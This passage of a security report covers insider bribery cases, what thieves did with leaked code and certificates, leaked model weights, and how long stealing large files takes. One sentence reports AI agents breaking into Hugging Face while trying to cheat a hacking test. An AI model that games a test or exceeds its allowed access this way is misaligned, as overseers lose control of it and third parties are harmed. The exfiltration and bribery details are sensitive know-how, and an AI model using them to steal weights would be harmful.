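A thief may be able to buy access without personally recruiting anyone. The Board described brokers who get into companies' networks, sometimes by recruiting insiders, and then sell the access on criminal forums, so an insider may never learn who used it.

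### The $1 million offer at Tesla

The most detailed record of an approach to an employee is the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Egor Igorevich Kriuchkov* (2020), a criminal complaint based on an FBI agent's affidavit. It does not name the employee's company, but Fortune (2020) identified it as Tesla, and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, confirmed this.

Kriuchkov, a Russian, had met the employee in 2016. In July 2020 he contacted him on WhatsApp, flew to the United States and drove to Nevada. He took the employee and two of his associates on trips, including one to Lake Tahoe, and paid for everything. In a bar on 3 August, he stacked their phones at arm's length and said his group would pay the employee $500,000 to put malware on Tesla's network, from a USB stick or an email attachment. A flood of junk traffic would distract the security staff while the malware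 copied data out, and the group would then demand a ransom.

The employee told Tesla, which called in the FBI. By 7 August agents were recording the conversations. That day the employee, by then an FBI informant, named the well-known price of $1 million. Kriuchkov later said the group had agreed to it. He also said it was more than the group had ever paid an insider.

He also said the group hoped to get $4 million from Tesla. The employee would get $1 million, Kriuchkov $250,000 and the boss $2 million. The malware would cost $250,000, leaving $500,000 for everyone else. It would take 10 to 12 days to prepare, and the group needed the employee to describe Tesla's network and permissions. The employee would then have to leave his computer running for six to eight hours.

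The two sides did not trust each other. The employee wanted $50,000 in advance, and Kriuchkov asked what would stop the employee from taking the money and doing nothing. The group eventually promised about $10,000 but delayed the payment because it was busy with another victim. The FBI arrested Kriuchkov in August 2020. He pleaded guilty the next year, and a judge sentenced him to time served.

### Coinbase's support workers

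Criminals stole customer data from Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange, by paying overseas support workers to copy names, addresses, account balances and images of identity documents, according to the company's *Protecting Our Customers* (2025). They wanted to pose as Coinbase and persuade customers to hand over their cryptocurrency. They also demanded $20 million from Coinbase to keep the theft quiet. The company refused and offered the same amount as a reward for information leading to their arrest and conviction. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notifications* (2025) lists 69,461 people affected.

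Some of the workers were employed by TaskUs, a Texas company that ran a support centre in Indore, India. *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025) reports allegations from a lawsuit against TaskUs that one employee began stealing data in September 2024 and helped recruit colleagues. According to the lawsuit, the criminals paid $200 for each photograph of a customer's account, and she sometimes took 200 in a day, which would come to $40,000. TaskUs disputes the claims and says it found only two employees who stole data.

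*Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* (Weiss and Roberts, 2025) cites a source who put TaskUs workers' pay in India at $500 to $700 a month. The newsletter writer Molly White cites reports of less than $5,000 a year. By either estimate, selling two to four photographs at the alleged price would have matched a month's wages.

Coinbase officially discovered the breach on 11 May 2025, but TaskUs had dismissed 226 workers from the Coinbase account in January. In its *Notice of Data Breach*, a letter to customers, Coinbase also says that its monitoring detected the improper access and that the workers lost their jobs before the ransom demand. The May date therefore seems to mark the demand rather than the first sign of theft. Coinbase dates the start of the theft to 26 December, which would mean that someone stopped the Indore workers within weeks. If the theft began in September, as the lawsuit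 alleges, stopping them took about four months.

In December 2025, police in Hyderabad arrested a former Coinbase support agent. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said there were "more still to come", according to The Week (2025).

### Screenshots from CrowdStrike

In November 2025 Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, the group that had threatened Salesforce's customers, posted pictures of internal systems at CrowdStrike, an American security company, and presented them as proof of a break-in through a supplier. CrowdStrike replied that it had fired an insider the month before for sharing pictures of his screen, and that its systems "were never compromised" (Paganini, 2025, *CrowdStrike denies breach after insider sent internal screenshots to hackers*).

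Unit 42, the research team of a rival security company, reports that the hackers said they had agreed to pay $25,000 for access to CrowdStrike's network. But Expert Insights' *CrowdStrike Fires Insider After Screenshots Sold To Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters* reports that they said they had paid it, and that the purchase included login cookies. Nobody has confirmed that they paid anything. Working cookies would have been far more useful than screenshots, but only until CrowdStrike cut off the insider's access.

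### A message to a BBC reporter

In September 2025, Joe Tidy, the BBC's cyber correspondent, reported that a stranger had tried to buy access to his work computer. The stranger, who claimed to work for the ransomware group Medusa, messaged him on Signal and offered him 15% of any ransom. The stranger soon raised the offer to 25% and suggested that the ransom could be 1% of the BBC's income. The BBC's income is more than £5 billion a year, so Tidy's share would have been over £12 million.

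Tidy consulted a senior editor and played along. The stranger offered a deposit of half a bitcoin, then worth about $55,000, and asked him to run code on his laptop. When he stalled, login prompts flooded his phone. He told the BBC's security team, which disconnected him from its systems as a precaution. Tidy wasn't sure the group had realised he was a journalist rather than an IT worker.

### What the offers were worth

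| Target | Task | Offer | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phone companies, 2021–22 | SIM swaps | Up to $20,000 a week | Number of takers unknown |
| Tesla, 2020 | Put malware on the network | $1 million | The employee reported it |
| Coinbase, 2024–25 | Copy customer records | $200 a photograph, allegedly | Data on 69,461 people stolen |
| CrowdStrike, 2025 | Share screenshots, possibly cookies | $25,000, according to the hackers | The company dismissed the insider |
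| BBC, 2025 | Run code on a laptop | 25% of any ransom | The reporter alerted the BBC |

Criminals promised both the Tesla employee and the BBC reporter a quarter of the expected ransom. Such promises cost the criminals nothing unless the attack succeeds, so they may be generous partly because they don't expect to pay.

At Coinbase, the bribes were small compared with the damage. If the criminals had bought one $200 photograph for every affected customer, they would have paid about $14 million. Coinbase's *Q2 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) records $307 million in expenses from the theft, about 22 times as much.

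Model weights could justify much larger offers. An offer of a quarter of the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train would be nearly $20 million. An extortion group would care more about how much the developer would pay to prevent publication, which might be less than the training cost. A state that wanted to use the model could pay more, and the most capable attackers RAND describes have up to $1 billion for a single operation.

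### Are outsourced workers the usual target?

Sergio Garcia, who runs a company that investigates cryptocurrency thefts, told Weiss and Roberts that low-paid support workers were the weakest point because they had a financial reason to accept bribes. A person familiar with the Coinbase case said the criminals had also approached other outsourcing companies, sometimes successfully. Lapsus$ also advertised for call centre staff.

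But Tesla's employee and the BBC's reporter worked directly for the companies the criminals wanted to attack, and CrowdStrike has not said whether its insider was an employee or a contractor. Five cases are too few to show a pattern. The criminals seem to look first for someone with useful access, and a low-paid person can be bribed for less. A $25,000 bribe is about three and a half years' wages for a worker on $600 a month and 18 days' pay for an engineer on $500,000 a year.

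High pay should therefore protect an AI developer's engineers from small bribes. It would help less if the offer were several million dollars, or if the engineer had debts or a grudge. It also wouldn't cover a supplier's technician who works on the same servers for much less pay. Cash is also only one way to recruit an insider. The engineers who took chip secrets from Samsung and TSMC were mostly helping a new employer or a former colleague.

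### Offers that nobody counts

We know about the offer at Tesla because the employee reported it, and about the one at the BBC because the target was a journalist. Most people who get such a message probably just delete it. An insider who takes the money and avoids detection also leaves no public case. Kriuchkov claimed that one of his group's insiders still worked for the victim three and a half years later. He was trying to reassure a nervous recruit, so his claim is weak evidence, but it is consistent with how a successful bribe would look to outsiders.

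This makes it impossible to calculate what share of employees accept. There also seems to be no public case of a criminal group bribing an AI company's employee for model weights, but that is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

### What could stop a bribed employee?

Two-person approval prevents anyone from carrying out a sensitive action alone. This would be impractical for a support worker who opens customers' accounts all day. Staff need to copy a model's full weights much less often, so requiring a second approval would add little work for an AI developer. But the rule fails if both people are corrupt. The lawsuit against TaskUs alleges that the thieves recruited colleagues and that even team leaders took part. An approver chosen at random from another team would be harder to corrupt in advance.

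Narrow permissions limited the loss at Coinbase. Its support workers could not see passwords or move customers' money, so the criminals had to trick each customer separately. A stricter system could let workers view a customer's account only while that customer has an open request for help. Someone selling 200 records a day would then have to fake 200 requests. At Tesla, a rule that work computers run only approved programs would have been more relevant, because the plot relied on the employee installing malware.

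Coinbase apparently caught the thieves through monitoring, and CrowdStrike found its insider through an internal investigation before his pictures became public. Both companies acted after some of the material had left. That delay might be tolerable with customer records, which leak a few at a time, but an alarm is too late once someone has copied a complete set of weights.

#### Paying people to report an approach

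Coinbase offered its $20 million reward for catching thieves after a theft. A company could also reward any employee who reports being offered a bribe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group approaches 20 employees separately. If each employee has a 2% chance of reporting the offer, the company has a 33% chance of hearing from at least one of them. If rewards and training increase each employee's chance of reporting to 20%, the company's chance rises to 99%. The warning may still come after another employee has accepted, but the company can then look for that person.

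Tesla's employee reported being approached without asking for money, and according to the affidavit, he cooperated with the FBI out of patriotism and a sense of obligation to the company. Some people might therefore report approaches without a large reward, and offering one could tempt others to invent them. It probably matters more that employees don't expect to suffer for speaking up. The BBC had good reason to disconnect Tidy, but an employee who expects to lose access to work or become a suspect may say nothing.

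#### The cost to everyone else

All of these measures also apply to honest staff. A company might ban phones or point cameras at desks to stop people from photographing screens. To spot employees whom thieves might recruit, it might look into their debts or read their private messages, which would be far more intrusive than logging who opened a file. Some companies might send staff fake bribe offers as a test, but an employee who has received one may assume the next offer is also a test and ignore it.

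Employees who did nothing wrong can lose their jobs after such a theft. TaskUs dismissed 226 people in Indore, although it says it found two thieves. According to the lawsuit, the company could not work out who else was involved. If so, better records of who had opened which accounts might have saved many of those jobs.

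## What did thieves and the public do with the leaked files?

Thieves have tried to sell stolen files back to their owners or to the highest bidder. Once files were public, criminals used Nvidia's to disguise malware, and fans played unfinished games and rebuilt old versions of Windows. But the programmers with the most obvious use for leaked Windows code refuse to look at it.

### Ransoms and sales

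| Files | Price asked | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Windows code, 2004 | $20 | Genovese sold two copies, both to investigators |
| Larson Studios' episodes, 2016 | Over $50,000 | Larson paid, but the thieves released the episodes anyway |
| CD Projekt Red's game code, 2021 | $1 million to $7 million | The thieves reported a sale, but the files spread within months |
| Apple drawings held by Quanta, 2021 | $50 million | Quanta did not pay, and the thieves published some drawings |
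| MSI's code and keys, 2023 | $4 million | MSI refused, and the thieves published files |
| Coinbase's customer records, 2025 | $20 million | Coinbase refused and offered the same sum as a reward |
| Mistral's code, 2026 | $25,000 | No confirmed buyer |

Of these victims, only Larson is known to have paid. Its experience doesn't show that paying never works, because the public cases probably overrepresent refusals and broken promises. If a company pays quietly and the thieves keep their promise, outsiders may never hear of the theft.

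The best-documented attempt to find another buyer followed the theft from CD Projekt Red. After the studio refused to pay, the thieves put its code up for auction at a starting price of $1 million, or $7 million for an immediate purchase. Video Games Chronicle's *Stolen Cyberpunk and Witcher data reportedly sold after ‘$7 million auction’* reports that they then withdrew it, saying they had accepted an outside offer on condition that they not sell or distribute the code again. The security company KELA believed the auction was real and the seller had the data, according to Computing's *Cyberpunk 2077 and Witcher 3 source code reportedly sold*.

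That doesn't prove anyone bought it. Nobody has publicly identified a buyer or a price, and thieves who got no bids would have had a reason to invent one.

If there was a buyer, the promised exclusivity did not last. The studio sent legal notices demanding that websites remove the files, but by early June people were reportedly cracking or sharing the archives' passwords. PC Gamer's *CD Projekt confirms stolen source code is being circulated online* (2021) noted that four months after the attack, the company still could not say exactly what the files contained.

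In April 2024 the thieves, now calling themselves HelloGookie, released a 750 GB archive of the studio's files and promised to reveal its passwords in stages, one for every $10,000 in donations. According to heise online's *Ransomware*, the password for *Cyberpunk 2077* was to be released last, at $40,000, and the group apparently had not raised that much yet. That total is less than 1% of the $7 million price from 2021.

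Source code is hard to sell for a high price, because the buyer cannot check that the seller has deleted every copy, and an honest company cannot use the code openly. Genovese made the only two confirmed sales in the table.

### Attacks on other people's computers

The files stolen from Nvidia included two code-signing certificates, which Windows uses to verify that a program comes from Nvidia. Within days of the leak, researchers found password-stealing and remote-control tools signed with the certificates, according to ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* (2022). The samples came from VirusTotal, a site where anyone can upload a file to check it for malware, so some may have been experiments rather than attacks.

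Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted some old certificates so that old devices would keep working. Microsoft could set Windows to reject these two, but that might also block older, genuine Nvidia drivers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware*.

Criminals kept using a stolen certificate after it was revoked. On 20 September 2022, more than six months after the leak, a malicious driver bearing Nvidia's signature appeared on VirusTotal. Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* (2022) linked it to criminals who used the Cuba ransomware. The driver was meant to switch off a victim's security software before the main attack. A computer may still accept a revoked certificate if it has not received the update that blocks it.

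The Nvidia theft gave the criminals a convenient disguise, but they could probably have managed without it. Over the same months they also used certificates from Chinese companies, and they got Microsoft's approval programme to sign some versions of the driver.

Leaked source code can also help attackers by showing them a program's mistakes. The Windows leak became public on 12 February 2004, and by 15 February someone had used it to find a flaw in Internet Explorer 5, Microsoft's web browser. The flaw let an attacker take over a computer by getting its user to open a specially made image. The finder had downloaded the code easily because so many people were hosting copies, according to eWeek's *First Fallout from Code Leak Hits the Web*.

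Microsoft had already found this flaw before the leak exposed it, and had fixed it in Internet Explorer 6 but not in older versions. IT World Canada reported that 17% of internet users still had a version of Internet Explorer 5. Dougherty (2004), in *Microsoft Internet Explorer contains an integer overflow*, dates Microsoft's fix for the older versions to 30 July, five and a half months after the flaw became public.

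People were still examining the same code in 2026, when *From Y2K to Patch Tuesday 2025* (Suiche, 2026) reported an AI agent's search through the Windows 2000 files. The agent listed 45 possible flaws, 11 of them with confidence. Four of those 11 matched flaws that Microsoft had fixed between 2006 and 2025, the last of them 25 years after Windows 2000 went on sale. Suiche withheld details of the other seven, which matched no published flaw, in case they still affect current versions of Windows.

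The four matches are weaker evidence of the agent's skill because descriptions of those flaws were already public. But Suiche also mentions a researcher who found two new Windows flaws, published in 2016, by reading a different set of leaked code. Attackers had used one of those flaws. Old source code can therefore stay useful to attackers as long as its owner keeps building on it.

MSI's leaked keys may be a risk for years because MSI cannot change which keys the computers it has already sold will accept. MSI advised customers to download firmware only from its official website, according to Help Net Security's *MSI’s firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked*. This protects them from a fake download page but not from an intruder who already controls the computer and installs malicious firmware.

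TechRadar's *Intel investigating BootGuard security key leak following MSI hack* reports that MSI rejected the ransom demand because it considered the theft no real threat to its business. The theft may not have threatened MSI's sales, but it put its customers at risk. There seems to be no publicly documented attack that used the leaked keys, though firmware attacks can be very hard to detect.

### Unfinished games and home-built Windows

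Fans of a game could use a leaked build immediately. The files stolen from Valve in 2003 included about 1,300 maps and a playable version of *Half-Life 2*, according to the fan encyclopedia Combine OverWiki (*Development of Half-Life 2*). WorthPlaying (2003) noted that a playable build of *Doom 3*, also unfinished, had leaked the year before.

The leaked *Half-Life 2* had darker, more industrial settings than the finished game, and fans have spent years trying to complete that abandoned version. Valve at first banned one such project, *Missing Information*, but later allowed people to play it. Kotaku Australia's *That Time A German Hacker Leaked Half-Life 2’s Source Code* reports that the project was later approved for release through Valve's online shop. Later efforts combine leaked files with interviews, concept art and footage from trade shows, according to TheGamer.

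A much larger Valve leak contained 12 TB of builds and other files from 2003 to 2013. PC Gamer's *A massive cache of Valve data has reportedly leaked online* says the leak reportedly included a complete 2009 version of *Portal 2*. Enthusiasts had recently spent four years recreating that version by hand.

Game source code has been less useful to fans. Some people compiled their own copies of *The Witcher 3* from CD Projekt Red's files. But the studio was about to release free tools for changing the game, so DSOGaming's *The Witcher 3 next gen leaked source code fully unlocked* predicted that the code would mainly interest people who wanted to learn how the studio made the game.

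Windows code took even more work. The 2020 leak contained much more than the incomplete files leaked in 2004, and within days an IT technician known as NTDEV had compiled Windows XP from it. Some of the compiled programs seemed identical to the ones Microsoft had sold.

However, the leaked XP code lacked the program that logs users in. NTDEV guessed that someone had removed its code because the program also checked whether a copy of Windows was genuine. In *Windows XP leak confirmed after user compiles the leaked code*, NTDEV said that the Windows Server 2003 code was more complete and had produced a workable installation. The videos of the XP build soon disappeared, according to Windows Central's *Windows XP leaked code compiled into working OS to prove authenticity*. Few people needed a working build of XP, since it was almost 19 years old and Microsoft no longer supported it.

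### Why Wine and ReactOS turn some programmers away

Wine is free software that lets people run Windows programs on other operating systems. Its developers have to imitate how Windows behaves, and they often have to work that out by running tests because Microsoft's documentation has gaps. The Windows source code would answer many of their questions.

The Wine project bars anyone who has seen Windows source code from contributing, with an exception for a few add-on components. The ban applies even to people who read the code with Microsoft's permission, not just those who read a stolen copy. When a programmer asked in 2007 whether it was enough not to copy anything, Wine's leader said it wasn't. "We can't afford to take any risks in that area," Julliard (2007) wrote in *Legal issues for contribution code into Wine*.

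The rule protects Wine in a possible copyright dispute. Evidence that the second programmer never saw the first program helps when the two programs contain similar code. Some projects ensure this through clean-room development, in which one person studies the original and describes what it does in writing, and another writes new code using only that description.

ReactOS is a project to build a free operating system compatible with Windows. In January 2006 its developers suspended work and withdrew their downloads to check about 3 million lines for stolen code, according to Feller's *ReactOS suspends development for source code review*. In a letter, ReactOS said that four developers had seen leaked Windows code before joining, and warned that the review could take years.

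The project let the four stay but barred each of them from working on the parts of ReactOS that corresponded to the code they had read. The letter accepted that copyright still applied, but argued that the leak had spread so widely that Microsoft could no longer call the code a trade secret. That argument was risky because the judge in the Genovese case had held that a trade secret can keep its protection after an illicit release.

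ReactOS later adopted a stricter rule, requiring contributors to swear that they have never seen the source code of any version of Windows, but suspicion of copying has continued. According to MSPoweruser's *A ripoff of the Windows Research Kernel*, a Microsoft engineer who had "glanced at" the project's code called it a "ripoff" of Windows code licensed to universities. An anonymous complaint to ReactOS listed files that supposedly matched leaked code. These are accusations, and programs that do the same simple job can look alike without copying, but answering them takes up volunteers' time.

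### Would everyone else hold back?

No established competitor is publicly known to have built a product from the game or Windows code in these leaks. Two likely reasons are that competitors feared lawsuits and that the code would often have been little help. A rival studio has its own engine, and its programmers would have to understand millions of lines written for someone else's tools before they could reuse any. The Wine project says that even descriptions of Microsoft's code would be of very little benefit, because Wine's design is so different.

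Careful copying would also be hard to detect. Anyone can compare ReactOS with leaked Windows files because both are available. But a company that keeps its own code private could borrow a competitor's idea without outsiders noticing, although a former employee might report it. The lack of known cases is therefore better evidence that companies avoid obvious copying than that nobody has learned from the leaks.

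Some organisations have less to fear from courts. South Korean courts have imprisoned some of the people involved in taking Samsung's memory-chip recipe to the Chinese company CXMT, but CXMT has kept growing. An intelligence agency looking for security flaws has even less to fear, since it doesn't sell a product that a competitor could examine.

The restraint at Wine and ReactOS is therefore weak evidence of what a state would do with a stolen AI model. The state could run the model on its own computers without showing the weights to anyone.

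### What did the leaks cost their owners?

Films offer the best measurement of lost sales. The researchers Ma, Montgomery, Singh and Smith took standard statistical models for predicting a film's box-office revenue and added a variable for whether the film had appeared on piracy networks before its release. They got this information from a website that tracked pirated copies. An early leak reduced revenue by 19% on average, according to their summary, *The Expendables 3 Leak and the Financial Impact of Pre-Release Piracy* (Technology Policy Institute), written after that film leaked in 2014.

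A film that would otherwise have taken $100 million would take about $81 million if it leaked before release. This 19% loss is relative to a film that pirates obtain only after its release, so it measures the added harm of an early leak rather than the total harm of piracy.

The figure is less certain because films don't leak at random. Comparing leaked films with others could understate the loss if pirates try hardest to get films that would have been unusually successful, or overstate it if badly run productions both leak more often and make worse films. The researchers say their result held up under several other methods, but no statistical model can fully correct for differences that nobody measured. The average is also a poor guide to the loss for any one film, or for films today, when people can stream a new release at home much sooner.

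Companies' own figures mostly cover the cost of dealing with an intrusion, not lost ticket or game sales. This is true of the $41 million that Sony reported and of Rockstar's $5 million. CD Projekt Red said publicly that it had redesigned its core computer systems, restricted access and expanded its security department, but its statement did not include the cost.

Sportskeeda reported that news of the code's sale delayed major updates to CD Projekt Red's games. The thieves had also locked the studio's computers, which would have disrupted work even if nobody had seen the code. Rockstar, whose computers kept running, said it expected no delay to *Grand Theft Auto VI*. These two cases suggest, but are too few to show, that locking a studio's computers delays a game more than leaking its code does. There seems to be no study of leaked source code comparable to the one on films.

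### Can anyone recall a leak?

No owner in these cases is known to have recovered every copy of a widely published file. Microsoft warned people who downloaded its code in 2004, but The Hacker News (2020) reported that Windows 2000 and NT 4 code was in the collection that appeared on 4chan 16 years later.

Legal notices can still help by removing a file from the websites that most people visit. Most cinemagoers won't search hard for a pirated copy, so this may save a studio some ticket sales. But removal does almost nothing to stop someone who wants to find a security flaw or study a rival's methods, because that person needs only one surviving copy.

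Thieves cannot reliably undo a leak either. Anyone could have saved Apple's drawings before REvil took them down.

Owners have had more success in making leaked files less useful. A company can change a stolen password in minutes. Microsoft can update Windows to reject a stolen certificate, though this works only on computers that receive the update. It can also fix a flaw that leaked code reveals. A studio cannot do anything comparable to a finished film, which plays just as well after the studio discovers the theft.

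## Have model weights themselves leaked?

Model weights have leaked several times, but no publicly confirmed leak has involved the weights of a leading closed model. The three best-known cases are an image model from the start-up NovelAI in 2022, Meta's language model LLaMA in 2023, and a Mistral language model leaked under the name "Miqu" in 2024.

| | NovelAI | LLaMA | Miqu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
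| File size | About 4 GB for the main model | About 236 GB for four models | 25.5 to 48.8 GB, depending on compression |
| Who had the file | Company staff, number not public | Approved researchers, number not public | Mistral and a few customers |
| Route | A hacker broke in | Someone posted the researchers' download | A customer's employee posted it |
| Time to wide distribution | Days after the break-in | A week after Meta began taking requests | On 4chan the day it was posted |
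| Developer's response | Copyright notices | Defended its policy, later sent copyright notices | Asked for credit |

### How the weights got out

NovelAI sells subscriptions to software that writes stories and draws anime-style pictures. It launched its image generator on 3 October 2022. NovelAI said that someone broke into its GitHub account and "secondary repositories" three days later. The company's code and models soon circulated by torrent. NovelAI did not publicly explain how the intruder got in. The weights probably came from one of the secondary repositories, because GitHub rejects normal uploads of files that large.

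GitHub (2022) recorded a takedown notice from NovelAI on 30 November, nearly eight weeks after the break-in. GitHub gave the owners of some or all of the affected repositories a chance to make changes before it disabled anything.

Meta, by contrast, chose to share LLaMA. It announced the model in February 2023 and let researchers apply to download it, approving them case by case, according to CyberScoop. *Runaway LLaMA* lists four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, the four models total about 236 GB, and the largest is about 130 GB.

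*Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, in Computing, reported that a torrent of LLaMA appeared on 4chan on 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests for access. Someone asked Meta, through its GitHub page, to add the torrent link there.

Meta has not said how many people it had approved by then, but with thousands of recipients a leak would have been likely even if almost all of them were trustworthy. In a US Senate letter (2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley complained to Meta that the leak had been predictable and had made the model available to anyone, without monitoring.

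A Meta spokesperson told CyberScoop that the company aimed to share such models with researchers so they could help evaluate them. Later in March, Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about a program that helped people download the files.

Mistral gave its model to far fewer outsiders. Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted it on Hugging Face, a site where people publish AI models, and an anonymous 4chan user linked to it the same day. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed within days that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. Mistral had made the model for "a few selected customers", but each of these companies may have let many employees open the file.

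Mistral does not seem to have tried to get the files removed. Mensch instead edited the files' description on Hugging Face, with the note "Might consider attribution". The files were still available on that page, miqudev's *miqu-1-70b*, about a year later.

### What people did with them

People could use NovelAI's leaked model almost immediately because NovelAI had built it by further training Stable Diffusion, an image model whose weights were already public. Free programs written for Stable Diffusion needed few changes to run it. Hobbyists also averaged its weights with those of other models based on Stable Diffusion, which can combine the models' styles. Many users believe that Anything V3, a popular anime model, was made this way.

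Analytics India Magazine noted that LLaMA was harder to run because of its size, although some 4chan members said they had it working on their own machines. About a week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, free software that could run the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop. The software stored each parameter in about 4 bits instead of 16, which cut that model's size from 14 GB to roughly 4 GB.

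It is hard to tell how much of this work depended on the leak. A Stanford team soon trained the smallest LLaMA to follow instructions, but Meta had meant to supply university researchers anyway. The leak mainly gave LLaMA to people Meta had not approved, and there seems to be no good measurement of what harm, if any, they did with it.

Miqu attracted attention because it was unusually good. In early tests by enthusiasts, it usually equalled or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's best public model, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. These tests are rough evidence, but Mensch's confirmation made the results more believable.

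The leaker had posted only compressed versions of Miqu, and another user soon converted one back to a less compact format. The conversion could not restore the detail lost in compression, but it made the model easier to modify. A hobbyist called wolfram then built a 103-billion-parameter model by repeating some of Miqu's layers.

In the disclaimer for *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, wolfram joked that nobody should use the leaked weights, then argued that copyright does not cover weights because a machine produced them. The legal question is unsettled. The Wine project, by comparison, turns away programmers who have even seen Windows source code. Wolfram's openness suggests that hobbyists feel much freer to use leaked weights than established software projects do to use leaked code, though a company with more to lose in court might be as careful as Wine.

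### Why the leaked models soon mattered less

Anyone who wants a good model to run privately now has better choices than these three. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, four and a half months after the LLaMA leak, and allowed most businesses to use it. In April 2024, less than three months after Miqu leaked, Meta released a Llama 3 model of about the same size. Mistral itself now gives away Large 4, which has about 14 times as many parameters as Miqu.

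By August 2026, people were downloading wolfram's Miqu-based files only 28 times a month. That figure covers one version on one site, but interest in the model had clearly faded. People still use the llama.cpp software, though, to run newer models.

A leak can matter very little when the developer soon releases the model openly. In July 2024, a post on Reddit's LocalLLaMA forum offered a file of about 820 GB, described as Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. Meta released that model openly about a day later, so the leak made it available only a day early.

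The same thing might not happen to a stolen frontier model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports that researchers see China's open models narrowing the gap with the United States. But a developer may keep a model secret because it can do something dangerous that no open model can, and a thief could then do a lot of damage before an open release caught up.

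### Are weights more like films or source code?

The LLaMA and Miqu leaks resemble the leaks of films through screeners and dubbing studios. Each developer gave copies to outsiders who had a legitimate use for them. One of those outsiders then passed on the Miqu file, and the same most likely happened with LLaMA. NovelAI's loss looks more like the thefts from game studios, in which a hacker got into the repositories and took both code and finished files.

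Recipients were the source in two of the three cases, but three cases are too few to show that recipients are the main danger to every developer. Meta and Mistral were exposed to this kind of leak because they handed out copies. A developer that lets customers use a model only through its own servers has no customers who can post the file, but its staff and any cloud company that holds a copy are still risks.

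Miqu also shows one way weights are harder to protect than films. A studio can send a dubbing firm a blurred or low-resolution copy that few people would enjoy watching. Mistral's model had about 70 billion parameters, which would take up 140 GB at 16 bits each. The largest leaked version was 48.8 GB, about a third of that, and enthusiasts still rated it among the best models they could get. Compressing weights this much therefore makes them easier to steal without making them much less useful.

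Marking the copies did not stop either leak. Mensch said the Miqu files carried a watermark. He quickly knew that a customer's employee was responsible, but he did not say that he had learned this from the watermark. Analytics India Magazine reported that LLaMA's leaker had left a unique identifier in the files. Meta does not appear to have named anyone publicly.

All three sets of files were much smaller than today's largest models. Kimi K3, at 1.56 TB, is about 32 times the size of the largest Miqu file and nearly 400 times the size of NovelAI's main model. Hobbyists could store and share the leaked files with ordinary equipment, so these cases are poor evidence of how hard it would be to copy several terabytes out of a guarded data centre.

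### Has anyone stolen weights since?

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case from 2025 or 2026 of anyone stealing, trying to steal or accidentally releasing weights that a leading developer meant to keep secret. But the leading developers do not seem to have given a general assurance that no theft has ever happened.

Reports of "model theft" in 2026 often concern distillation, which copies a model's abilities without taking its weights. The OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes firms that allegedly used large numbers of accounts to distill Claude, Anthropic's model. In September the NSA, FBI and CISA accused six China-based companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

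Other incidents exposed code. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. The known breaches at Mistral and OpenAI that year involved repositories and credentials.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which stores both public and private models, while trying to cheat in a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face reported that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*), so they apparently did not reach customers' private model files.

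The lack of known cases is very weak evidence about theft by spies, because they have no reason to post what they steal. The NovelAI, LLaMA and Miqu leaks don't show how often states try to steal weights, how often they succeed, or how well defences work around a model that a developer keeps on its own servers and lets few people copy.

The available evidence about those defences is not very reassuring. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a Financial Times report from 4 December that security reviews had placed both companies at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale, a level meant to stop criminal groups but not a capable state. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, which is a fair reason to doubt the exact rating. But Anthropic had itself said in its August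 risk report that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or states using chains of previously unknown software flaws.

The Financial Times' sources described weak protection but did not report a theft. Still, a company that cannot reliably keep a state's hackers out may also take a long time to notice them, as happened at the chip company NXP.

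## Does the size of a file protect it from theft?

Size did little to protect the files in the thefts described so far. A terabyte is not much data to send, though it is a lot to store. Most of the thefts came to light because the thieves announced them. Model weights could be an exception, because a thief needs nearly the whole file and the developer can limit how much data leaves the servers that hold it. How much that limit helps depends on how much data the model's customers need and how quickly the developer notices an intruder.

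### How long does a file take to send?

The time a transfer takes depends on the file's size and the speed of the connection:

transfer time in seconds = bytes × 8 ÷ bits per second

Network speeds are usually quoted in bits, and a byte is eight bits, so one terabyte is 8 trillion bits. At 100 megabits per second (Mbit/s), which many homes have, sending it takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. At 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s), it takes 2.2 hours. Real transfers are somewhat slower because other traffic shares the connection and computers have to resend lost data.

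By the same formula, copying 100 TB from Sony in 60 days would have required a constant speed of about 154 Mbit/s. A film studio's connection could probably carry that, so the required speed alone does not disprove the 100 TB claim.

A slow connection makes size matter much more. At 10 Mbit/s, 2 TB takes about 18.5 days, which gives the owner time to notice.

### How the thefts came to light

The table below covers twelve of the larger or better-documented thefts. A dash means that there is no public figure.

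| Theft | Claimed | Published | Confirmed | Length of access | How it came to light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sony Pictures, 2014 | Tens of TB | About 220 GB, plus films | – | About two months | Message on employees' screens |
| NXP, 2017–20 | – | – | – | About two years | Investigation of a break-in at another company |
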